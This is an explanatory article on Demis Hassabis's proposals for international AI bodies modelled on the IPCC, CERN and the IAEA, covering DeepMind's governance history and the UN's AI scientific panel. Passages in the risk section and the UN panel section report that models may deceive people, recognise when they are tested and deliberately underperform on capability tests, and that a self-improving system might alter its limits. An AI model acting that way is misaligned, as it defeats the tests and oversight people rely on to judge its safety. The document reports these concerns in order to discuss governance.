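# Demis Hassabis's Proposals for International AI Institutions, from the IPCC, CERN and IAEA Models to the July 2026 Standards Body

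## Who Demis Hassabis is and why he looked to international institutions

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher, born in London in 1976, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and led it until August 2026. He has argued for years that advanced AI needs international institutions, and his reasons have changed less than the institutions he proposes. He has named three existing ones as models: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European particle physics laboratory CERN, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In July 2026 he published a plan for a US-led Standards Body that would test the most capable AI models before release. He modeled this body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that regulates American brokers.

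### Career

Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. He co-designed the game *Theme Park* at 17, later ran a games studio, and earned a doctorate on memory and imagination at University College London. He founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, another researcher at the university, and Mustafa Suleyman, a family friend. In a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published, Hassabis recalled that their business plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Investors were puzzled, and the company started with a couple of million dollars.

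Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It did not disclose the price, but *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP story, cited reports of between $400 million and $500 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. This made him the head of a frontier lab, an organisation that builds some of the most capable AI models of its day.

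His scientific standing rests largely on AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The Nobel Prize's fact page, *Demis Hassabis*, records his quarter share of the 2024 chemistry prize for protein structure prediction, work he presented with John Jumper. DeepMind had about 150,000 experimentally determined structures to learn from, and it went on to publish predictions for some 200 million proteins for free. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that the predictions would have been hugely valuable as a proprietary asset, but that one organisation could have explored only a small part of their uses, and that DeepMind had depended on public data in the first place. The decision seems to reflect a taste for shared science. Google could also make it without any rival's agreement, which is not true of anything he has since proposed for AI as a whole.

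On August 5, 2026, three weeks after publishing the Standards Body plan, Hassabis gave up his job as chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab and reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he wanted the time and space to concentrate on the big picture and to influence what was coming. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* reported that a flagship model was months behind schedule, morale was low, and senior researchers were leaving for competitors, which is compatible with the reason he gave. He now has more time to argue for new institutions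 but less direct say over whether Google's own models go through the tests he wants.

### What he means by AGI

Much of the urgency in his proposals comes from artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a term people use for quite different things. Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. In a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, he said that the brain is the only proof anyone has that general intelligence is possible, so nobody can be sure a machine is general until it matches the whole range of what brains have done (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science*).

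Hassabis regards the brain as a biological approximation of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm given unlimited time and memory. He thinks the brain could in principle learn anything computable. Real brains and machines are finite, so each has to specialise to some extent, but he cares about the potential to learn almost anything.

To meet the definition, a system must be consistent and original. A system that solves olympiad problems but gets a reworded school arithmetic problem wrong is not consistent. To test originality, Hassabis suggests training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He wants a system that can come up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis, not just prove a famous one. On a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he also counted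 working robotics as part of AGI.

This is a higher bar than many of his competitors use. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, put the usual alternative to him, AI that does economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. Hassabis thought people had watered down the term AGI, sometimes to raise money. Even so, at Davos he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, and at Stanford he spoke of 2030, give or take a year.

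The difference between definitions of AGI matters less for his institutional proposals than one might expect, because some of the harms he has in mind would occur before AGI arrives.

### Two classes of risk

In the interview with Perrigo, Hassabis sorted the dangers into "two main buckets". One is misuse. AI is a dual-purpose technology, and a system that searches for medicines can search for toxins if somebody inverts its goal. The difficulty is giving researchers access to such systems while denying it to malicious individuals and what he called rogue nations. Openly published models make this harder, since anyone in the world can use them for anything.

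By July 2026 he was giving a timeline for this worry. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described current AI-driven cyber risks as "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have those capabilities, along with more serious biological and nuclear ones. He also stressed that the big labs' proprietary models would bring risks, a significant concession from someone then running one of those labs.

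The other class is loss of control. As AI systems act more autonomously, their makers have to understand what the systems are doing, keep them within limits, and make sure that a highly capable, self-improving system cannot change those limits. Hassabis pays special attention to deception. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed by Versolexis, he argued that nobody should build systems capable of deceiving people, because such a system could get around the other safeguards. If a model can behave well while being examined and badly otherwise, good results on the other tests mean very little.

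He does not put a probability on losing control. He told Perrigo that eminent researchers disagree about it, which he took as a sign that nobody yet knows enough to quantify the risk. He thought control might turn out to be easier than the pessimists expect, but he still considered the risk significant and wanted the research done in advance. At Davos he described technical safety as a "very tractable problem" if the field has the time and space to work on it.

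That condition is why Hassabis focuses on coordination. He thinks good researchers can find the answers, but that they may run out of time because of the race. Someone who believed that no amount of research would make such systems controllable would want a ban, while someone who expected companies to solve the problem in the ordinary course of business would see little need for new institutions.

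### The argument for international action

Hassabis has made the case in pieces, across several interviews. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems spread across borders, and so do their harms.
2. Competition rewards haste. Whoever spends longer on safety loses ground to whoever doesn't.
3. Rules that bind only some countries leave the others free to race.
4. Therefore the most important safety standards have to be international.

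The first premise matters most for misuse. Hassabis told Perrigo that these systems can end up all around the world wherever people build them, and he wanted international standards for how developers build them, what goals they give them and how people use them. One permissive country can undermine a careful one, because a national regulator can keep a dangerous model off its own market but cannot recall copies already circulating abroad.

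Hassabis's second premise, as he told the Stanford audience, is that the labs are in a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two labs each have a new model and can either release it now or test it for another three months. Releasing now wins customers if the rival tests, and avoids losing them if the rival releases. Each lab therefore does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release poorly tested models when they would have preferred two well-tested ones. Hassabis sees this dilemma both between companies, for which he called the contest "pretty life or death", and between the United States and China. A purely American agreement could settle the race between companies without stopping the one between the two countries.

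Hassabis's own conduct fits a prisoners' dilemma, in which a player who sincerely wants restraint still races. Fortune (2026) reported that he responded to the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT with "This is war", and also that he had a gnawing feeling that getting AGI safely "over the line for humanity" mattered more than the commercial race.

The dilemma may not be a true one, though. Hassabis also says that the lab leaders all want to avoid a catastrophe. If they fear one enough, each would prefer to hold back provided that the others did, and they lack only assurance about each other. His answer to a question at Davos suggests this. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of Robert Wright's newsletter, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied, "I think so." An institution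 would need to impose penalties if the dilemma is real, but if the leaders lack only assurance, they may need little more than verification, a trustworthy way of checking that the others are keeping their promises.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Hassabis stated it at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing communiqué. He said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) that rules have to be international or nations will compete. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, accepts much of the diagnosis. When the moderator at Davos suggested that he could simply slow down, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. But unlike Hassabis,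 he concluded that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining race would be between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work that out.

This is a serious challenge to premise 3, because countries that control an input everyone needs can slow the others without their consent. Slowing them this way depends on export controls that work and a government willing to keep them, and the moderator pointed out that American policy was then to sell China the chips. It also wouldn't affect capable open models that anyone can already download. Still, the challenge suggests that an agreement among a few countries could achieve more than Hassabis's argument implies.

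Even if countries accept this conclusion, they may not be able to act on it, and Hassabis has doubts of his own. In Paris he pointed to climate change as a discouraging precedent. Two months later he told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate to come quickly enough to make a meaningful difference, and that he was counting on technology, including AI. That view is hard to reconcile with a plan for AI safety that relies on collective action on a shorter deadline. The best reply is probably that far fewer parties have to agree on AI, since only a handful of companies build frontier models. By April 2026 he was talking to Stebbings about a "very fragmented international system" and aiming for a set of minimum standards.

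### Three jobs for an institution

Press coverage of Hassabis's ideas has tended to conflate different kinds of international AI body. When he called for something like the IPCC in October 2023, Das (2023), in *Google UK's Head of AI thinks it is an existential threat*, described it as an independent governing body. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* described a body like the IPCC and CERN for regulating AI, although neither institution is a regulator.

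It helps to separate three jobs:

- **Assessing the science.** The IPCC reviews published climate research and reports on it to governments.
- **Carrying out research.** CERN is a physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern jointly.
- **Inspecting or enforcing.** The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects for diversion to weapons.

Each job addresses a different problem that Hassabis identified. He said at Stanford that leading scientists would not agree on even a short list of necessary checks. An assessment panel could at least establish where they differ and why. A joint laboratory would bring together researchers who now race against each other. An inspectorate would deal with any lab or country that did not cooperate. The jobs also partly depend on one another, because a panel can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot stop its release, and inspectors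 need an agreed standard to apply.

His main proposals, in order of date, are these:

- October 2023: bodies like the IPCC and CERN
- January 2026: scientific collaboration as AGI approaches (Davos)
- April 2026: a body like "the atomic agency" (the Stebbings interview)
- June 2026: a research facility like CERN (the published Stanford talk)
- July 14, 2026: a US-led Standards Body, in Hassabis, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*

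## From a company ethics board to international bodies, 2014 to 2023

Hassabis first tried to restrain AGI by contract, attaching conditions to Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind about who would oversee the technology and whether armies could use it. He then spent years trying, mostly in secret and without success, to get the oversight he thought Google had promised. By October 2023 he was publicly calling for international bodies, during an AI race that no single company's ethics board could have contained.

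Much of the inside story comes from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, author of the Hassabis biography *The Infinity Machine*. He spent more than thirty hours in conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Other people also leaked information to Mallaby, so the story is not only Hassabis's version.

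### The conditions of the 2014 sale

In an interview with Jack Goldsmith, *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, Mallaby said DeepMind's sale to Google had two conditions: Google would not use DeepMind's AI for military purposes, and an ethics committee separate from Google's corporate leadership would oversee the technology.

The Economist's magazine *1843* published more details in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary of the story, *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the acquisition. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an Ethics Board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might ever build. The board's membership was secret, though all three founders were rumoured to be on it. A person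 familiar with the deal told the magazine that the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing.

If that is accurate, Google made an extraordinary concession. It paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a laboratory and agreed not to control the AGI that the laboratory existed to build. But the board's control began only with AGI, and a system could do a great deal of harm before it met Hassabis's demanding definition. And if the founders did sit on the board, it protected the technology from Google without making the founders accountable to anyone else.

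The board's bigger weakness was that it could bind only DeepMind. Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by gathering the best developers into a single team, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography. DeepMind held a safety board meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman. In a passage quoted in the review, Mallaby writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis. The passage describes Hassabis's anger, and Musk would presumably tell the story differently, since he had his own worries about Google controlling AI. In 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, a second well-funded lab over which DeepMind's board had no authority.

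### The attempts to gain independence from Google

Mallaby told Goldsmith that Google "kind of reneged" on the oversight it had agreed to. From 2016 to 2019, Hassabis fought what Mallaby calls a secret battle, under the name Project Mario, to make Google's leaders accept an independent safety board. Hassabis wanted it to stay secret, and when Mallaby learned of it from leaks, Hassabis's general counsel tried to tell Mallaby he could not publish it.

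In Mallaby's account, the effort faded after 2019, but The Wall Street Journal dated its end to 2021. The newspaper's May 2021 story, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), reported that DeepMind's founders had looked at a legal structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout among the other options. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, and Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the attempt was over. The two chronologies may both be right if the campaign for a safety board faded while talks about DeepMind's legal form continued.

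Hassabis also told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Fudzilla (2021) reported that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had moved to Google the year before, already sat on the board, and that DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join him. The 2014 committee, by contrast, was meant to be separate from Google's leadership.

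It is puzzling that the founders spent years seeking independence if they already had a legally solid contract. Perhaps the contract covered little besides AGI, which would have left Google in charge of everything DeepMind built before then. Or perhaps the founders' legal rights gave them little power over the company that paid for their computers. Perrigo makes a similar argument, that Google has leverage over Hassabis because only a few technology giants have the computing power needed to build AGI. Google could also reorganise the lab around him. 9to5Google noted that DeepMind's commercial health work had moved to Google's health division in 2018, which raised fears about data privacy. DeepMind Health once had an Independent Review Panel, and The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, another review of Mallaby's book, counts that panel among a series of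 failed experiments in governing AI.

By the time of the Goldsmith interview, according to Mallaby, there was no safety and ethics oversight board, and Hassabis had a different justification. Mallaby said Hassabis believed that being a good member of Google's team gave him a seat at the table, so he could speak up for safety when it really mattered. Mallaby called this "flimsy scaffolding". The argument has some merit, since the head of a lab can hold back a model in a way that a professor can't, and Mallaby conceded that the race would have continued if Hassabis had quit. But it depends on Hassabis keeping his job.

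When Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, Google did not appoint another, and his successor runs the lab from California, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). In the same magazine's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that London remained central and DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

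### What became of the limit on military use

The military condition did not last either. Perrigo wrote in April 2025 that the pledge "is no more" and that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the armed forces of the United States and Israel, among others. He asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to have a chance at building AGI.

Hassabis said he didn't think so, and gave two reasons for the change. The world had become more dangerous, and he no longer took it for granted that democratic values would win out. Openly published models had also made AI widely available. He wanted to focus the work that only DeepMind could do on areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought the company had a moral duty to help. He maintained that the underlying principle was still that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm and the work must respect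 international law and human rights.

But a ban is easier for outsiders to check than a balancing test. An outsider who learns that an army is using DeepMind's models knows that Google has broken a ban. Under a balancing test, Google weighs the benefits and harms itself, and the outsider would also need to know how it had done so. The argument from availability may justify selling an army something it could download anyway, but it does not justify selling it Google's best models, which it couldn't download.

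The dispute sharpened in 2026. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a blog commentary, covers the resignation of Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and his account of trying and failing to stop a deal with the US Department of War. According to the post, the deal lets the department use Google's models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. This is a critic's summary, but the terms it describes are far from the 2014 condition, which ruled out all military use.

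Both parts of the 2014 agreement therefore depended on Google choosing to keep honouring them. An outside institution might have enforced them, but Google, its rivals and their governments would first have had to be persuaded to accept one.

### Four institutions that DeepMind researchers considered

In July 2023 eleven researchers published a paper on what such institutions might look like. They included Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind, Miles Brundage of OpenAI, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Hassabis was not among them, so the paper is evidence of what people at his company were thinking, not of his own views.

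*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) starts from much the same premise as Hassabis, that AI and its harms cross borders, and warns that a country that regulates its own companies may still fail to protect even its own citizens. It lists eight tasks that might need to be done internationally, from safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and describes a few early efforts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the G7 were among those working towards a shared view of AI's risks and opportunities. Standards organisations had started on technical norms, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chips or chipmaking equipment to China, but hardly anyone was checking whether developers followed any rules.

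The authors then group the jobs into four possible bodies:

| Proposed body | Main function | Existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on risks and opportunities | The IPCC, and similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries adopt them, perhaps monitor compliance | The IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
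| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more of the world access to advanced AI | Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research on a large scale | CERN and the fusion project ITER |

The Commission would bring experts together to assess matters such as dual-use capabilities or the effect of regulation on innovation. Ho and colleagues think this could help governments act before a danger materialises, when no disaster has yet made it urgent. Their main worry is that the Commission would have little science to assess, since research on the risks of advanced AI was sparse in 2023. For comparison, they note that 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment.

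The thin research literature on AI also makes political pressure harder to resist. Climate scientists can point to a robust discipline when a government pressures them, but government-nominated AI experts would have less to point to. The paper recommends a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, and suggests that the Commission could stimulate research by organising conferences and publishing research agendas. It also favours broad geographic representation for legitimacy, but acknowledges that this might make agreement harder. It concludes that the Commission's aim is worthwhile in most circumstances but that a broadly representative Commission might not achieve it. Less formal scientific panels might keep up better with the technology.

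**The Governance Organization** is the closest of the four to a regulator. How close depends on how it checks compliance, and the authors describe a range of options:

1. Countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement.
2. The organisation examines whether countries have adopted good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them. ICAO does this for aviation and FATF for money laundering.
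3. Inspectors detect and visit large data centres, which would partly resemble IAEA safeguards.

It is harder to get countries to agree to the proposals further down this list. A state might fear that others would cheat, or that inspectors would expose its secrets to an adversary. The paper gives two reasons for some hope. Training an advanced model takes so much compute that it requires large data centres, which are hard to hide, and automated monitoring could examine a training run without revealing its contents. But the paper also notes that negotiations over verification were fraught for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention.

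To encourage countries to join, Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to AI technology or computing resources. Members might also refuse to import AI from countries that the organisation had not certified, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. The import ban seems to me the most promising part of the proposal, or at least the part that relies least on goodwill, because a company that wanted to sell abroad would have a reason to press its government to join.

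Speed and scope are harder to fix. International standard-setting is slow, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and available everywhere, so the organisation would constantly have to revise what it controls. A small group of like-minded countries could move faster, but the authors warn that it may find it harder to enlist others later, a risk that also applies to Hassabis's US-led plan of July 2026.

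The Collaborative would buy or develop advanced AI and share it with countries that the market serves badly. More speculatively, it could offer access as a reward for accepting safety rules, or use its own systems defensively, for example to repair security holes in critical infrastructure. But a system good enough to find those holes can also help someone exploit them, so sharing it widely would spread the danger, while restricting it would defeat much of the purpose. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" suggests excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends. It also questions whether access is the main thing poorer countries lack, since people need education, infrastructure and local businesses to make use of AI.

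**The Safety Project** would recruit leading researchers and give them compute, engineers and access to the labs' models. Unlike CERN, it need not be a collaboration between governments. It could draw safety researchers away from the labs, where they can see how developers build the systems and influence the work directly, though dual appointments might help. Access is the bigger obstacle, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or clone the model by studying its outputs. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can do some work, such as designing tests, without seeing the weights, and that those who study a model's inner workings may not need the newest model.

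Unlike CERN, which runs its own accelerators, the Safety Project would have to borrow its most important equipment, AI models, from companies with commercial reasons to refuse. DeepMind's founders had been in a similar position when they asked Google for oversight that the company could refuse.

### OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate

OpenAI had made a more forceful proposal two months earlier. In *Governance of superintelligence*, posted on May 22, 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI dramatically more capable than AGI. An international authority would cover every project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their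 models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects.

As steps toward such an agency, they proposed that companies voluntarily adopt some of the rules it might one day impose, and that individual countries then implement them. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Separately, they suggested that the leading developers might join a government project or agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grew each year.

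Ho and colleagues cite this short OpenAI post among earlier proposals for a governance organisation, but they are much less committed to inspections, which they treat as one of the more intrusive possibilities. They also spend longer on why a country would agree to inspections, a question the post leaves mostly open.

Setting the threshold for inspection is also difficult. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Suppose an agency inspects every training run that costs more than $100 million. Two years later a developer could reach the same performance for about $10 million, and two years after that for about $1 million. The agency would have to keep lowering its threshold and monitoring more developers, or let equally dangerous models go uninspected. A threshold based on capability avoids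 this problem, but inspectors can't measure a model's capabilities from the electricity used to train it.

OpenAI also wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to develop models below the threshold without licences or audits, and it considered the risks of AI systems at the time comparable to those of other internet technologies. The proposal would therefore have placed little burden on the products OpenAI was then selling. This made it easy for OpenAI to endorse, though it does not mean the proposal was insincere.

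### Hassabis's statement before the Bletchley Park summit

The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023, and Hassabis may have helped bring it about. Advisers to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Hassabis's biographer, Mallaby, that Hassabis had suggested earlier that year holding an international discussion of AI safety and inviting China. Hassabis never mentioned this to Mallaby, who told Goldsmith that pursuing safety ideas out of public view was Hassabis's style.

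He was more open the week before the summit, in an interview with The Guardian. According to IBTimes UK, he named three models in this order:

1. **The IPCC.** Setting up a similar body would be the first step towards regulating AI.
2. **CERN.** He said he would love to see an equivalent for AI safety, which the outlet describes as overseeing research globally.
3. **The IAEA.** He also wanted an equivalent of the nuclear agency, though the outlet does not say what he wanted it to do.

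Das, reporting on the same interview, mentions only the body like the IPCC, so the evidence for the order and the other two models is a single second-hand report. That report does show that Hassabis was citing the IAEA well before his 2026 interviews.

Hassabis said that the international community had taken too long to coordinate its response to climate change, that people were now living with the consequences, and that the world could not risk a similar delay with AI. Das adds that Hassabis welcomed a $10 million AI safety research fund from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which was to support better tests of advanced models. The fund was small compared with the cost of an institution like CERN.

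Neither outlet reports any reservations from Hassabis about these bodies. Ho and colleagues worried about thin science, access to models and reluctant governments, and he may or may not have shared those worries. Like theirs, his list pairs the IPCC with assessment and CERN with safety research, but it has nothing like their Collaborative for spreading access. The overlap doesn't show that he got his ideas from the paper, because others had already made similar proposals. Ho and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal for an intergovernmental panel on AI, and IBTimes UK notes that Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had recently called for one too.

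OpenAI wanted companies to start following an inspectorate's rules right away, while Hassabis wanted to start with a scientific panel. His order makes sense if governments will accept inspectors only once they agree on the danger. But the IPCC, the climate precedent he chose, had been publishing assessments for decades while governments delayed, which is a reason not to rely on a panel alone for long.

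## A scientific panel modelled on the IPCC

Of the three institutions Hassabis named in October 2023, the IPCC has the closest counterparts in AI today. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Both publish much more often than the IPCC, largely because governments do not have to approve the text. Like the IPCC, they cannot make anyone act on their findings. They also cannot make an AI company share its data, which matters more for AI than for climate.

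### How the IPCC makes an assessment

The IPCC does no research of its own and only assesses what other scientists have published. The rules that the IPCC (2013) adopted for its reports set out roughly this procedure:

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting. The member governments then decide whether to go ahead, and agree on the scope, schedule and budget.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. An elected bureau selects from these lists, and from outside them if it wants to, aiming for a range of views and normally at least two authors from developing countries.
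3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
4. The authors revise the draft, and governments and experts review it for at least another eight weeks.
5. The authors write a final draft, and governments comment on its summary for policymakers.
6. Government delegates approve the summary line by line. They accept the long chapters behind it without going through the wording.

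The IPCC afterwards publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so anyone can see which objections the authors rejected.

The line-by-line approval gives the reports much of their political weight, because a government whose delegates have agreed to every line of a summary will find it awkward to dispute the science at the next climate negotiation. But the delegates can also press for softer wording. The summary must also be "policy-neutral", so the authors can describe the effects of a given level of emissions but can't tell countries which level to choose.

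Authors also have to use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, based mainly on how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can therefore include an alarming possibility and label it as poorly supported, rather than overstate it or leave it out. Under the rules, they should also identify competing views that have significant scientific support.

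The IPCC has no power to regulate. It cannot cap emissions or inspect a power station, and a country that ignores its reports breaks no IPCC rule. Hassabis called a similar body the first step towards regulating AI, but others would have to take the later steps.

The procedure is also very slow. The sixth assessment cycle ran from October 2015 to July 2023, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. The seventh has stalled because governments failed at five sessions in a row to agree on when to deliver the main reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*. Some want them in 2028, in time for a UN review of progress on climate. At a session in March 2026, Saudi Arabia and India asked for a delay to 2029, after a crucial climate conference in 2028, according to the Jakarta Post's *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet* (2026). China, Kenya and Russia also favoured a longer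 timetable because they said developing countries need more time to review the drafts, according to Carbon Brief's *Frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. That complaint may well be fair, but the governments whose approval gives the reports their weight can also delay them until they are no longer useful.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park asked for a series of reports without creating a permanent organisation to write them. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on international institutions with Ho, chairs the series. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) had an advisory panel to which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content. Governments can therefore advise, but unlike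 at the IPCC, they can't strike out a sentence.

The second edition came out on February 3, 2026, shortly before a summit in India where it was meant to inform discussions, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The team also publishes shorter "key updates" between the annual editions. The second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on November 25, 2025, and covered technical safeguards and risk management. The number of companies with a risk management framework had more than doubled that year, but nobody could yet tell how well the frameworks worked in practice. Bengio said in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the aim was to give decision-makers timely information before the next full report.

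The series covers only general-purpose AI, and concentrates on its capabilities, its risks and how to manage them. These topics are close to Hassabis's concerns. The UN panel covers a much wider subject. Its first report cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly.

### The UN's scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out its mandate. The panel synthesises existing research in an annual report, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it, and in thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. It may not deal with military AI, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about a race between states. The panel also treats malicious uses of chemistry and biology as outside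 its mandate insofar as they concern the military.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio chairs both projects and one draws on the other, so agreement between them does not amount to two independent confirmations.

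The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's mandate without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). Two Americans and two Chinese sit on the panel, so both countries' scientific communities are represented, but only the Chinese government supports it. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%.

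The panel's formal independence is quite strong. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the UN does not review or approve what they write. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how this came about in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say over the panel's administration and more say over who joined it, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Yet four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms, and Oweke doubts the panel can avoid undue industry influence. He also notes that the General Assembly did not specify how the panel should settle its rules of procedure, whereas the IPCC has a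 plenary of governments to do so.

Funding is a weaker point for the panel. The General Assembly told the UN to support it out of existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without the money or in-kind help it received from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

The panel published a Preliminary Report on July 1, 2026, and plans its first comprehensive report for 2027. The Preliminary Report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) covered topics from farming to children's rights, but several findings bear directly on Hassabis's fears about loss of control. Models increasingly deceive people in practice, the panel wrote, and may recognise when someone is testing them. A model that does both could deliberately score badly on a test for dangerous capabilities. The panel has since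 issued thematic briefs, including one on a security incident in September. Another, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* (UNIN), appeared in a UN library in November and concluded that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models.

### Writing without government approval

At the United Nations press conference on July 1, Bengio said the panel keeps science apart from policy because when people mix evidence with preferences, "the truth gets distorted". He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep the two apart. The policy discussion takes place instead at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026.

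This arrangement protects the text. If the panel had copied the IPCC, a government that had voted against its members could have contested their summary sentence by sentence. But no government has endorsed the findings, so any government can ignore the report without contradicting itself. As Oweke notes, too much government involvement damages a panel's credibility, but a panel completely cut off from governments can become irrelevant to them. The trade-off seems right for AI, because a summary that took years to negotiate would describe systems nobody used any more. Hassabis, however, wanted a panel as a step towards regulation, and government approval is what ties the IPCC's science to politics.

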